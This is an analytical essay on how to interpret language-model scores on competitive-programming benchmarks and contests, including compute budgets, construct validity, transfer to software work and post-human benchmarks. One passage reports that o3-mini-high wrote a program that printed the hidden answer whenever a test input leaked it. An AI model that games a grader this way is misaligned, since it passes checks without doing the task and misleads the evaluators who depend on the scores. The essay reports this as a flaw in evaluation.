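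The amount of computing used varies even more than these conditions do. o4-mini-high cost about 10 cents per problem in LiveCodeBench Pro. Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at once in the run at IOI 2026 in which Ultra-CC outscored the best human.

### Whole systems or equal resources

Ficek and colleagues describe their IOI 2026 result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, not with equal resources. This comparison is reasonable because contest rules limit time, submissions and internet access, but not how much a contestant has prepared. Contestants with years of coaching are scored the same way as those who taught themselves. If the question is whether a machine can win under the contest's rules, the whole system matters, including its tools and its selection method. The whole system also matters to organisers who worry about cheating,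 since a cheat would use the best one available.

The argument for equal resources is that scores rise with the amount of compute used. If one laboratory's model wins gold by generating 1,000 programs per problem and another's narrowly misses it with ten, the medal doesn't show which model is better. It is also weak evidence of how well the model reasons in a single attempt, which is often what people take it to measure.

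However, it is hard to decide which resources should be equal. Giving the model and the contestants five hours and 50 submissions each is simple, but limiting the model to as many programs as a person could write would remove one of the main advantages of using a computer. Equal spending might even favour the model. At o4-mini-high's average price, 1,000 programs for each of six IOI problems would cost about $630, probably less than most countries spend to train a contestant and send them to the olympiad.

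The contest's own limits are the best standard for comparing a model with human contestants, provided that the researchers also publish how many programs and how much computing power they used. Comparisons between models need an equal budget for each model, and preferably scores at several budgets, because the ranking can change with the budget. On IOI 2025, for example, Nano-CC was 17 points ahead of Ultra-CC after one round but 34 points behind after five.

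## What a contest score says about ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people claim it measures. Good test cases, fair time limits and equal submission limits make a contest score more accurate, but they don't show which ability it measures. When a model solves 80% of a set of contest problems, people may take this as evidence of skill at contest problems, of general reasoning, or of usefulness in software work, but each of these claims needs different evidence.

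### The best case for each reading

The claim about contest skill needs the least support, because the benchmark tests that skill directly. If the problems are new and the official judge accepts the model's programs, the model can solve contest problems. But the score also depends on which problems the setters choose. Zheng and colleagues found that the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900 over a series of recent contests. They suggest that setters may have started choosing problems that are hard for models, to deter cheating.

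A program can also pass without solving the problem. For one interactive problem, o3-mini-high wrote a program that checked whether the input included the hidden answer, as it does in a special testing mode, and, if so, printed it. The normal judge leaves the answer out of the input, but a badly built harness might include it.

A high contest score may reflect general reasoning because a hard problem requires the solver to turn a story into a precise question, find a method, and make sure it works in every case. Statistical studies of benchmarks also suggest that language models' abilities are correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A single general factor, meaning a hidden quantity that would make all the scores rise together, accounted for 65.6%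 of the variation. If contest benchmarks behave like the others, a high contest score is evidence of broader ability.

These correlations come from comparing different models, though. Larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, so the correlations don't show whether training one model on one kind of task also improves it at others.

The best evidence that contest scores reflect ability in software work comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. As OpenAI's models went from a Codeforces rating of 808 to 2724, they also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in a project's code. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 improved on that by 8.6 points, and an early o3 improved on o1 by 22.8. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 small development projects, o1-preview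 beat GPT-4o by about 10 points and o1 gained another 3.

Contest and software scores rose together, but better contest skill may not have caused the software gains. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, which could have improved both. Software scores for o1-ioi, the version of o1 with extra training on programming problems for the olympiad, would be a better test, but the paper doesn't discuss any.

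### What the medallists found in 2025

LiveCodeBench Pro, published in June 2025, tried to both report and explain contest scores. Olympiad medallists labelled each of its 584 problems by the techniques it needs and by what makes it hard. A knowledge-heavy problem is much easier for someone who already knows the right technique, such as the two markers in pair counting. A logic-heavy problem needs a long, careful derivation. An observation-heavy problem depends on one insight, and the program that uses it may be only about twenty lines long.

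Without tools such as a compiler, the best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The published percentages for easy and medium problems are all multiples of 1/71, so they seem to come from 71 problems in each tier, not from the full set. The 53.5% would then be 38 out of 71, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 65%.

Models did worst on observation-heavy problems, and reasoning helped least there. DeepSeek-R1 was rated nearly 1,400 points higher on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements, than DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without reasoning. R1's gain on game theory was one of the smallest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on game theory with reasoning than without it.

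Game theory was among the five categories in which o4-mini improved most when it had ten attempts instead of one. Zheng and colleagues explain that solvers can often guess the key fact in such problems, so a score based on many attempts may reflect lucky guesses as well as insight.

The medallists read line by line through the rejected programs by o3-mini and by people with similar ratings, and recorded whether each failure came from the idea or its implementation. Faulty algorithm logic caused 34 more failures for o3-mini than for the people, and faulty implementation logic caused 25 fewer. Only the human programs had mistakes in initialising variables or in input and output format.

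Zheng and colleagues conclude that high scores come largely from precise implementation and tools, not from superior reasoning. The failure counts alone don't prove this, because each group had 125 failures. A group with fewer coding mistakes must therefore have more failures of other kinds, even if its ideas are just as good. Matching the groups by rating makes it less likely that the models' ideas are just as good, because a model with equally good ideas and better code should have a higher rating than the people. But the match is imperfect, since people earn their ratings under time limits and with a compiler.

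The study's ratings also fit poorly with its conclusion. Without tools, it rated DeepSeek-R1 at 1442 and DeepSeek V3 at 557, so reasoning and the training that produced it seem to have added nearly 900 points.

### What later models changed

Newer models soon solved some of the hard problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists results on 167 LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the second quarter of 2025. The percentages imply that 97 were easy, 57 medium and 13 hard.

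| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 91.8 | 59.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.8 | 45.6 | 7.7 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 84.5 | 29.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 solved three of the 13 hard problems (23.1%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 54%. It solved one of the 17 hard problems from the first quarter (5.9%). GPT-5.2 also came out months after these contests, so contamination may have raised its scores. These results show that a model could solve some hard problems, but they are weak evidence of how often.

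Progress is clearer on the medium problems, where GPT-5.2 solved 34 of 57, twice as many as o4-mini. Comparing GPT-5.2's 59.6% with o4-mini-high's 53.5% in the original study would understate this progress, because the newer medium problems were much harder for o4-mini.

Ficek and colleagues later measured 83.8% for GLM 5.2 on LiveCodeBench Pro as a whole, the highest score among the ten models they compared. This score can't be compared with scores on a single tier. With the mix of problems in the table, a model that solved every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score 92%, so GLM 5.2 could have reached 83.8% without solving any hard ones.

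Higher scores also don't show whether models still make the same kinds of error. *Idea First, Code Later* partly retests this by giving 19 models expert-written plans. With the plans, the average pass rate rose from 23.2% to 37.7% overall, and from 8.0% to 16.5% on the hardest third of the problems. The plans removed about half of GPT-5's failures, so missing ideas could account for those, but they removed only about a fifth of the average model's failures.

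This can be true even though the medallists found that implementation is a strength of models, because models may make fewer coding mistakes than people of similar rating and still make many. Some of the remaining failures may come from models misunderstanding the plans. DeepSeek-R1 solved 28.9% of the problems without a plan, 43.4% with the expert's plan and 45.8% with its own plan. The last two scores are only two problems apart, but the expert's plan should have had a clear advantage if it supplied everything except the code.

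The finding that faulty ideas are common is better supported. The study used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the models' own plans with the experts', and the most common fault for most models was a wrong algorithm. Claude models were an exception, with relatively more plans that were correct but too slow. Gemini agreed with the human medallist about the correctness of 18 of the 22 plans they both judged.

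The medallists also found that o3-mini often got idle verdicts on interactive problems. Li and colleagues often saw these verdicts with GPT-OSS-120B but rarely with GPT-5.2. Neither of these later studies compared the models' programs with human ones line by line, so the evidence that human and model errors differ still comes only from o3-mini.

### Training aimed at contests

Developers can raise a model's contest score substantially by training it on contest problems. Ficek and colleagues started with Nemotron-3-Nano, a small NVIDIA model. They first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate 1.2 million reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, rewarding the model for each program that earned full credit. The table gives single-attempt scores in percent.

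| Stage | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC 2025 | IOI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano before contest training | 17.6 | 16.9 | 21.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 70.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 51.0 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher | 69.5 | 65.8 | 55.3 |

Ficek and colleagues removed the test problems from the training data, so the trained model's gains are good evidence of skill at new contest problems. But a score on one benchmark can overstate that skill. The model slightly outscored its teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro but trailed it by about 15 points on ICPC problems, although the ICPC set has only 12 problems.

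They warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. All their tests were contest problems, so the results don't show whether the model also improved at other kinds of reasoning.

A high contest score is weaker evidence of general ability when models can also reach it through specialised training. Suppose half of all models are strong general reasoners, and 90% of those score above 70% on a contest benchmark. If only 10% of the other models score that high, a model that does so has a 90% chance of being a strong general reasoner. If contest training becomes common and 60% of the other models also score above 70%, that chance falls to 60%.

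A high score would then still be evidence of general ability, but weaker. Contest training might also improve general reasoning, which would make the inference sounder than this example suggests. To judge a particular model, it helps to know what its developers trained it on and how it does on tasks they didn't train it for.

The type of training may also affect how broadly a model improves. Supervised fine-tuning produced 53.1 of the model's 54.0-point gain on LiveCodeBench Pro. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning. This is some reason to expect the small model's gains to be narrower than those of OpenAI's reasoning models, which came largely from reinforcement learning, but nobody has compared the two directly.

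### Contest scores and software scores

A model with a higher contest score doesn't always have a higher software score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues report both scores for four models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the last column in the table, tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands. All scores are in percent.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
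|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 87.2 | 50.2 | 21.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 78.7 | 60.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.6 | 69.2 | 40.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.3 | 38.8 | 8.5 |

The three models with the highest LiveCodeBench scores rank in reverse order on both software benchmarks. Across all four models, the rank correlation between LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified is only 0.2. Four models are too few to estimate the correlation in general, but Qwen's 19-point lead over Nemotron-Cascade-2 on 500 software tasks is too large to be chance.

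Nemotron-Cascade-2 beats Nemotron-3-Nano on contest problems and software engineering tasks, and NVIDIA built both models from the same base model. This doesn't show that contest skill carried over to software engineering, because Nemotron-Cascade-2 was also trained on about half a million software engineering examples.

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer in the other direction. They tested seven public models that other developers had trained to fix issues in repositories, which had raised the models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. On 341 LiveCodeBench problems, two scored higher than the models they were built from and five scored lower. The changes ranged from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 8.5, and most were small enough to be due to chance.

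Shibaev and colleagues also made three kinds of task from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing method (a function that belongs to a class), finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one. After the training, six of the seven models got worse at finishing methods, and six got worse at repairing them. But six got better at writing missing methods, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, so Shibaev and colleagues' conclusion that the training didn't transfer is slightly too strong.

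Two of the models they tested before any such training show that the relationship can be mixed. Qwen3-32B scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 28.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It also led on SWE-bench Verified, 23.0% to 7.0%. But the two were almost equal at repairing Django methods, and Qwen3-32B was nearly 17 points behind at finishing them.

A contest score may predict some kinds of software work better than others, because software work isn't a single skill. *DevBench* (2026) compared nine models in six programming languages on six kinds of developer task. The correlations between kinds of task ranged from 0.16 to 0.74, with the lowest between using a library's functions correctly and understanding the purpose of code.

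Training can carry over between software tasks. Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 1,700 repository and command-line tasks to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its scores rose on all six software benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where each task is to build a whole system over several hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one.

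Before this training, the model often came close to finishing a task. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. Mehta and colleagues found that the trained model was more careful to implement every requirement, test its work and keep existing features intact. In an earlier project, they trained a model on office work with no software tasks, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Software work may therefore depend partly on a general ability to finish long tasks, which contest problems test much less.

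The training method may partly explain why these results differ from those of Shibaev and colleagues. Of the seven models, only DeepSWE-Preview, trained only with reinforcement learning, improved on more of the four other tests than it got worse on. One model is weak evidence, though, and Kimi K2.7 Code is also far larger than any of the seven.

None of these studies directly tests whether contest training improves software work. A simple experiment would be to run the contest-trained version of Nemotron-3-Nano on SWE-bench Verified and compare its score with the 38.8% that Yang and colleagues list for the original. A clear gain would support the broader reading of contest scores, while no gain would suggest that the training mainly taught contest skills.

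### Short, fully specified and self-contained problems

Shibaev and colleagues object that self-contained algorithmic tasks only weakly resemble real software development. The pair-counting statement fits in a paragraph, includes every constraint, and requires a new program that depends on no other code. In software work, the request might be "The voucher page is slow and sometimes counts the same pair twice." A developer has to find the relevant code among thousands of files and work out whether counting a pair twice is a bug or intended. They must then make the change without breaking features the request doesn't mention.

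The usual defense of these simplifications is that they make exact, automatic judging possible. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* calls contest problems an ideal testbed because they are objectively gradable. For a problem like pair counting, an automatic judge can check thousands of programs without human opinion. This is much harder with real software. In the original SWE-bench, some tasks had vague descriptions, and some tests were so specific that they rejected correct solutions, so people had to check the tasks by hand to produce SWE-bench Verified.

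A repository score can also be harder to interpret because, according to Shibaev and colleagues, it mixes writing code with searching a repository, using tools and following a particular workflow. A model may fail because it never found the right file, even if it could have written the fix. In a contest, the problem statement contains everything the model needs, so a failure is better evidence of weak problem solving or coding.

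But automatic judging doesn't require short or self-contained problems. Mehta and colleagues used 1,000 training tasks in real repositories, with hidden tests for the requested change and further tests that checked whether existing features still worked. This was possible because experts had written each requirement so that a test could check it. Preparing such tasks takes much more work than reusing contest problems, and the tasks still leave out part of the job, since a developer often has to find out what the user wants before anyone can write such requirements.

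The reply is therefore a good reason to use contest problems to measure algorithmic problem solving, but it doesn't show that the scores predict usefulness in software work. Someone who needs a fast method for a precisely stated problem can learn a lot from a contest score. For a team choosing a model to maintain its own code, Shibaev and colleagues recommend having people try the candidates on the team's tasks, because general leaderboards don't reliably distinguish models of similar ability.

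## What harder contests can still measure after models outscore the best humans

In June 2025, the hardest contest problems still seemed far beyond language models. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* tested 12 models on 235 problems from IOI and the ICPC World Finals, with five attempts at each problem. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had the best pass@1, which the paper gives as 15.1% in its introduction and 15.85% in its results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 11.4%. The 15.85% gives equal weight to o4-mini's pass rates on the ICPC and IOI problems, but ICPC supplied more of the problems, so the model's pass rate over the whole set is about 18%.

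By August 2026, AI systems had outscored the best human contestants at ICPC, AtCoder and IOI. Benchmark builders can respond by scoring cost as well as correctness, using optimisation problems with no known best answer, or writing problems harder than those in any human contest.

### How AI systems passed the best contestants

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, the best of the 139 university teams solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2025). Its first answer was correct on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Both models could compile and test code but had no internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming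 contest*, the programs went straight to an official ICPC judge.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the ICPC World Finals in a combined 677 minutes, which would have put it second among the university teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that it also solved Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through adjustable ducts. ICPC confirmed that Google's programs were correct but didn't examine the system that wrote them.

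Scores rose from o4-mini's 25% on older ICPC problems to 12 out of 12 on new ones in only three months, but the conditions also changed. The 25% was for a single attempt at each problem, and with five attempts o4-mini reached 43.84% on the same problems. At the finals, several Gemini agents worked on each problem, ran their code and built on one another's attempts. A benchmark that scores single attempts can therefore seem to leave much room for improvement when complete systems are already close to the maximum score.

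AtCoder's World Tour Finals has an algorithm division, which sets problems with exact answers, and a heuristic division, which asks contestants for the best solution they can find to one open-ended problem. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the heuristic division after ten hours. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* reports that he scored about 9.5% higher than OpenAI's model, which came second. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

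In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions of the AtCoder contest. It solved all five algorithm problems for the maximum 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, which on AtCoder's points table means solving problems A and B, worth 900 points each, and one of the two worth 2,500. None of the 12 human finalists solved C or E in the seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* notes that OpenAI sponsored the event, but the system competed in public on the organisers' problems.

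A month later, NVIDIA ran its Ultra-CC system on the IOI 2026 problems during the olympiad. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best contestant scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but IOI didn't supervise the run, so the score is unofficial. The system wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem and submitted at most 50.

NVIDIA's margin was also small enough to depend on luck. Five later runs with a simpler version of the method scored between 495.0 and 545.8. At least one of them would have finished just behind the best human, although the mean of 521.72 was still 23 points ahead.

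### Two perfect scores on one board

The 19 November 2026 version of Vals AI's IOI leaderboard lists 47 models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score 100% on the 18 problems from the last three olympiads.

The harness is stricter than the olympiad in that a model can't submit anything during its attempt and never receives a score. Each model works through a coding agent called OpenCode in a sandbox without internet access. It has the problem statement, samples, sample grader and C++ compiler that a contestant gets, and it can write and run its own tests. When the model finishes, the harness grades only its final program on the official tests, subtask by subtask.

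An IOI contestant who submitted a pair-counting solution with a 32-bit total would lose points on the last subtask and know that something was wrong. A model on this board gets no such feedback, so it would have to test a long list unprompted. An earlier version of the board let models use a grading tool, and Vals AI keeps those results separate because they aren't comparable with the current ones.

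Without feedback, a model also has to judge whether its own program is right. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* tested this in 2025 by asking models to assess their own solutions. It reports AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct program higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best solver, o4-mini, scored 0.63, while ChatGPT-4o scored 0.84. The paper takes this as a sign that the abilities to solve problems and to judge solutions develop separately. But ChatGPT-4o's pass rates imply only about 16 correct programs out of 1,175, so its AUC is uncertain.

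The leaderboard still separates most models. Two have perfect scores, and the other 45 range from 2.44% for Mercury 2.5 to 96.89% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with the median model at 52.5%. Score differences at the top are much less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 56 of the 1,800 available points, and it could have lost them all on one problem. The perfect scores also don't prove that the two leaders would solve every olympiad problem, because a model that fully solves 85% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of solving 18 in a row.

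### Scoring cost, tokens and time

When two models both solve every problem, one may still cost less to run. Vals AI publishes the average cost, tokens and time per test alongside each score. The table lists six of the models.

| Model | Score (%) | Cost | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.00 | $5.31 | 8.22 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00 | $6.50 | 0.96 | 32 |
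| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89 | $1.26 | 0.97 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17 | $7.98 | 4.50 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.56 | $0.20 | 4.46 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.94 | $14.17 | 21.86 | 258 |

Comparing costs shows progress that is mostly not visible in the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a sixth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored less than six points higher, too small a difference to establish with 18 problems. GPT-6.1 Sol also came within about three points of the leaders at a quarter of Argon's cost. For 41 of the 46 models with a listed price, another model scored at least as well at a lower cost.

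Cost, time and token count can rank models differently. Argon was cheaper and faster than Astra but used more than eight times as many tokens. Its count implies about 5,600 tokens per second, which is implausibly fast for writing, so it probably includes text that the agent reread at every step. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Time depends on how busy the company's servers are. Cost is the most useful of the three for a customer, but it depends on what the company charges, so a price cut would improve a model's result without any change to the model.

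Cost and token use also can't be compared with humans, because nobody records what it costs a contestant to solve a problem, and people don't use tokens. Time can still be compared, because IOI gives contestants five hours for three problems, an average of 100 minutes each. Kimi K3 would need nearly 13 hours to do three problems one after another, but it would finish within the five hours if it worked on all three at once.

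Developers can keep lowering the cost of solving a problem after scores reach 100%. The differences will matter less as they shrink, since few users care whether an olympiad problem costs one cent or two. Contamination could also distort cost before it affects the score. A model that remembers a solution can skip most of the reasoning, so an old problem may look cheap to solve even when the model could have solved it without remembering the solution. Cost comparisons therefore need new problems as much as score comparisons do.

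### Contests without a known best answer

AtCoder's heuristic contests score the quality of a solution instead of passing or failing it. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes a 2021 problem in which contestants choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route that serves them. There are roughly 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to check. Contestants often use simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a solution. Early on, it accepts some changes that make the solution worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre route.

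Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, worked with AtCoder to turn 40 past heuristic problems into a benchmark. *ALE-Bench* (2025) found that models did very well on some of these problems but were less consistent than people. A model can test its program, look at a picture of the result and revise it for hours, so the benchmark measures sustained trial and error as well as the quality of the model's first idea.

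Each problem has its own scoring formula, so raw scores can't be added together. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, the benchmark converts each score into a "Performance" value with a method similar to Elo ratings. *KAPSO* (2026) lists results for two systems based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model only refined its solutions in sequence, it scored 1198, around the middle of the human field, at a total cost of $111. Sakana AI's specialised ALE-Agent scored 1879, placing in the top 6.8%, but cost $1,003.

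ALE-Agent also entered live contests. It came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025 and first in a four-hour contest that December, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI says the win cost about $1,300, including 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But its rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active users.

The way ALE-Agent won makes its score harder to interpret. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the December problem, had expected language models to struggle because a good solution seemed to need insight from experiments. Nochide found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs. The agent had tried a huge number of variations and found an effective form of simulated annealing that Nochide hadn't anticipated. According to Sakana AI, a person might revise a program a dozen times in four hours, while an AI system can revise it about 100 times. Short contests therefore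 favour systems that can try many things quickly, and in 2025 ALE-Agent did worse in two-week contests.

As with contest ratings, human ranks stop being informative once models outscore the best humans, and the raw margin doesn't help much. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists the scores from the December contest, in which ALE-Agent beat the best human by 0.08%. Psyho won by 9.5% in 2025, but on a different problem with a different scoring formula, so the larger margin doesn't necessarily mean a more impressive win.

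Contests could instead measure how long people need to match a model's score. The 2026 heuristic final gave contestants two days to work on one problem. Entrants had to wait five minutes between submissions, and new inputs decided the final ranking, which limits the value of tuning a program to the visible tests, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. Understanding AI reports that the organisers also chose a problem meant to suit people. Afterwards, Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score. Organisers could test this by letting the finalists continue until one of them caught up, though few experts would have weeks to spare.

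*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) instead compares coding agents with specialised software that implements the best human-designed algorithms for two classic problems: finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and ordering jobs that pass through the same series of machines. These programs draw on decades of research and provide the same standard every time. But their methods are published, so an agent may reproduce a known algorithm rather than design a new one.

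Optimisation problems can still saturate. In a routing problem, a shortest possible route exists even if nobody knows its length, and once several systems come close to it, the problem can no longer separate them. In the December contest, the first and fifth human scores were only 0.28% apart. This may mean that little room for improvement was left, or that the scoring formula compresses large differences. For some problems, mathematicians can calculate a limit that no solution can beat. If the limit for a route is 100 km and the best known route is 101 km, no new route can be more than 1% shorter. Benchmark results would be easier to interpret if they were published with such limits where they exist.

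A more immediate problem is that researchers rely heavily on one contest, AHC039 from 2024, in which a program draws a polygon that meets certain constraints. ALE-Agent's program would have come fifth, and another system improved it to second place. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* then slightly beat the best human score, as did an agent in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), a study of how value statements in an agent's instructions affect its work. But beating the human winner on AHC039 is weak evidence of ability across all 40 problems. *KAPSO* notes that ALE-Agent's high score there didn't carry over to similar contests. The contest is also old enough that newer models may have seen its winning programs.

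Small samples also make comparisons between systems unreliable. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gave three methods 50 programs each on a ten-problem version of ALE-Bench. Independent random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more elaborate system, on eight of the ten problems. This is a good reason not to credit an elaborate system for what repeated sampling can do, but it doesn't prove that sampling is better. Two equally good methods would split ten problems eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

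Graded scores can still reveal differences that a pass rate misses. *FrontierCS* (2025) scored models on open-ended algorithmic problems and also counted how often they beat a trivial solution. Claude Opus 4.5 beat it on 54% of problems and Grok 4 on only 15%, yet their average scores were almost equal, at 14.95 and 13.67. Grok must have scored much higher on the few problems where it beat the trivial solution. Human experts scored 95.41, while the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 29.37, or 52.06 when taking the best of five attempts. These models are a year old, so the gap may be much smaller now.

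### Problems harder than any human contest

Setters could also keep exact answers and make the problems harder. The 2026 AtCoder final was a step in this direction. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. The Decoder reports that the system usually solved an entire earlier contest in under an hour. In the final, D took about three hours and E took longer. The system's score was perfect, but its solving times still showed which problems were hard for it.

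Ordinary contests rarely reach that level. On 21 November 2026, only one of 519 contestants in a top-division Codeforces round solved problem E2, about a two-player game, and did so in the 110th minute of the two-hour contest. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes an informal test of three models on that problem five days later. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. Claude Opus 5.5, whose tools the testers had switched off, returned only a command for checking its guess.

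Both programs matched a brute-force solution on small cases and agreed on six large ones. The testers didn't submit them to the Codeforces judge, so they could share a mistake or run too slowly on some inputs. The comparison with people is also uneven, because contestants had seven problems to solve in the two hours. Even so, a problem that almost no one in a strong field solved no longer looks hard enough to distinguish between the leading models.

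Harder problems would measure whether a model can find ideas that the best people miss within a few hours, but they would have little of the human data that makes contest problems useful. If nobody solves a problem, its difficulty rating has no upper limit, and percentiles and medal thresholds are meaningless when every person scores zero. The human results would show only that, for example, none of 12 finalists solved the problem in seven hours. Giving experts a week would restore a human reference, but only for the few problems they had time to attempt.

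Someone must also know the correct answer to each problem. A setter has an advantage over a contestant because the setter can start with an unusual idea and build a problem around it. The answer is still difficult to check, because a brute-force program can confirm only small cases. Models could help write problems, but the experts who reviewed AutoCode's problems judged very few of them fit for a top contest.

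Such a set couldn't distinguish between models until some of them began to solve it, and it might not stay useful for long after that. Minaiev said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the 2026 AtCoder problems six months earlier. Few new problems of this quality appear each year, too. AtCoder's algorithm final supplies five a year and IOI six, and ICPC has scheduled its 2026 World Finals for April 2027. Five or six problems are enough to show that a system is extraordinary, but too few to reliably rank two systems that both solve most of them.

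### Uses below the frontier

Understanding AI concludes that the 2026 finals were probably people's last realistic chance to win a programming contest against the top AI models. The evidence also suggests that ordinary contest benchmarks can no longer show which of the strongest systems is best or how far it is ahead of people. These benchmarks can still serve as a minimum standard, since a new flagship model that scored 70% on Vals AI's board would clearly be behind its rivals.

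Most models aren't flagships, and contest problems still give useful information about them. Ficek and colleagues' Nano-CC uses about 3 billion of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for each token, while NVIDIA's general Ultra model uses 55 billion. On single attempts at IOI 2025, Nano-CC scored 48.5% and Ultra scored 45.5%. On the ICPC problems, Nano-CC scored 51.0% and Ultra scored 54.0%, so the two were about equal overall. A company that needs contest-style algorithms could use this result to justify choosing the far cheaper model, but it would need other tests before using Nano-CC for anything else.

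Contest problems can also measure how much ability a model loses when it is made faster to run. Before IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues compressed Ultra-CC by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation). Together with a few related settings, this made the model produce text 3.7 times as fast, but its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. They accepted the loss because a faster model could write more programs in five hours, though someone who wanted one good answer might have chosen the slower version.

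This is a regression check, in which developers rerun the same test after changing a model to see whether anything got worse. Old problems are less of a drawback here because both versions were trained on the same data. If a model has memorised the answers, though, the check may test its memory more than its reasoning. Six problems are also too few to cover every skill, so a change could make a model worse at geometry, for example, without affecting the score.

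A model that solves every problem easily might lose some ability and still score 100%, so a regression check could miss the loss. Developers can avoid this by lowering the token limit until the model starts to fail some problems. GPT-6 Astra used nearly a million tokens per test for its perfect score on Vals AI's board, and a limit of 100,000 would probably lower its score. No human results exist for such a limit, but developers don't need them to compare two versions of the same model.
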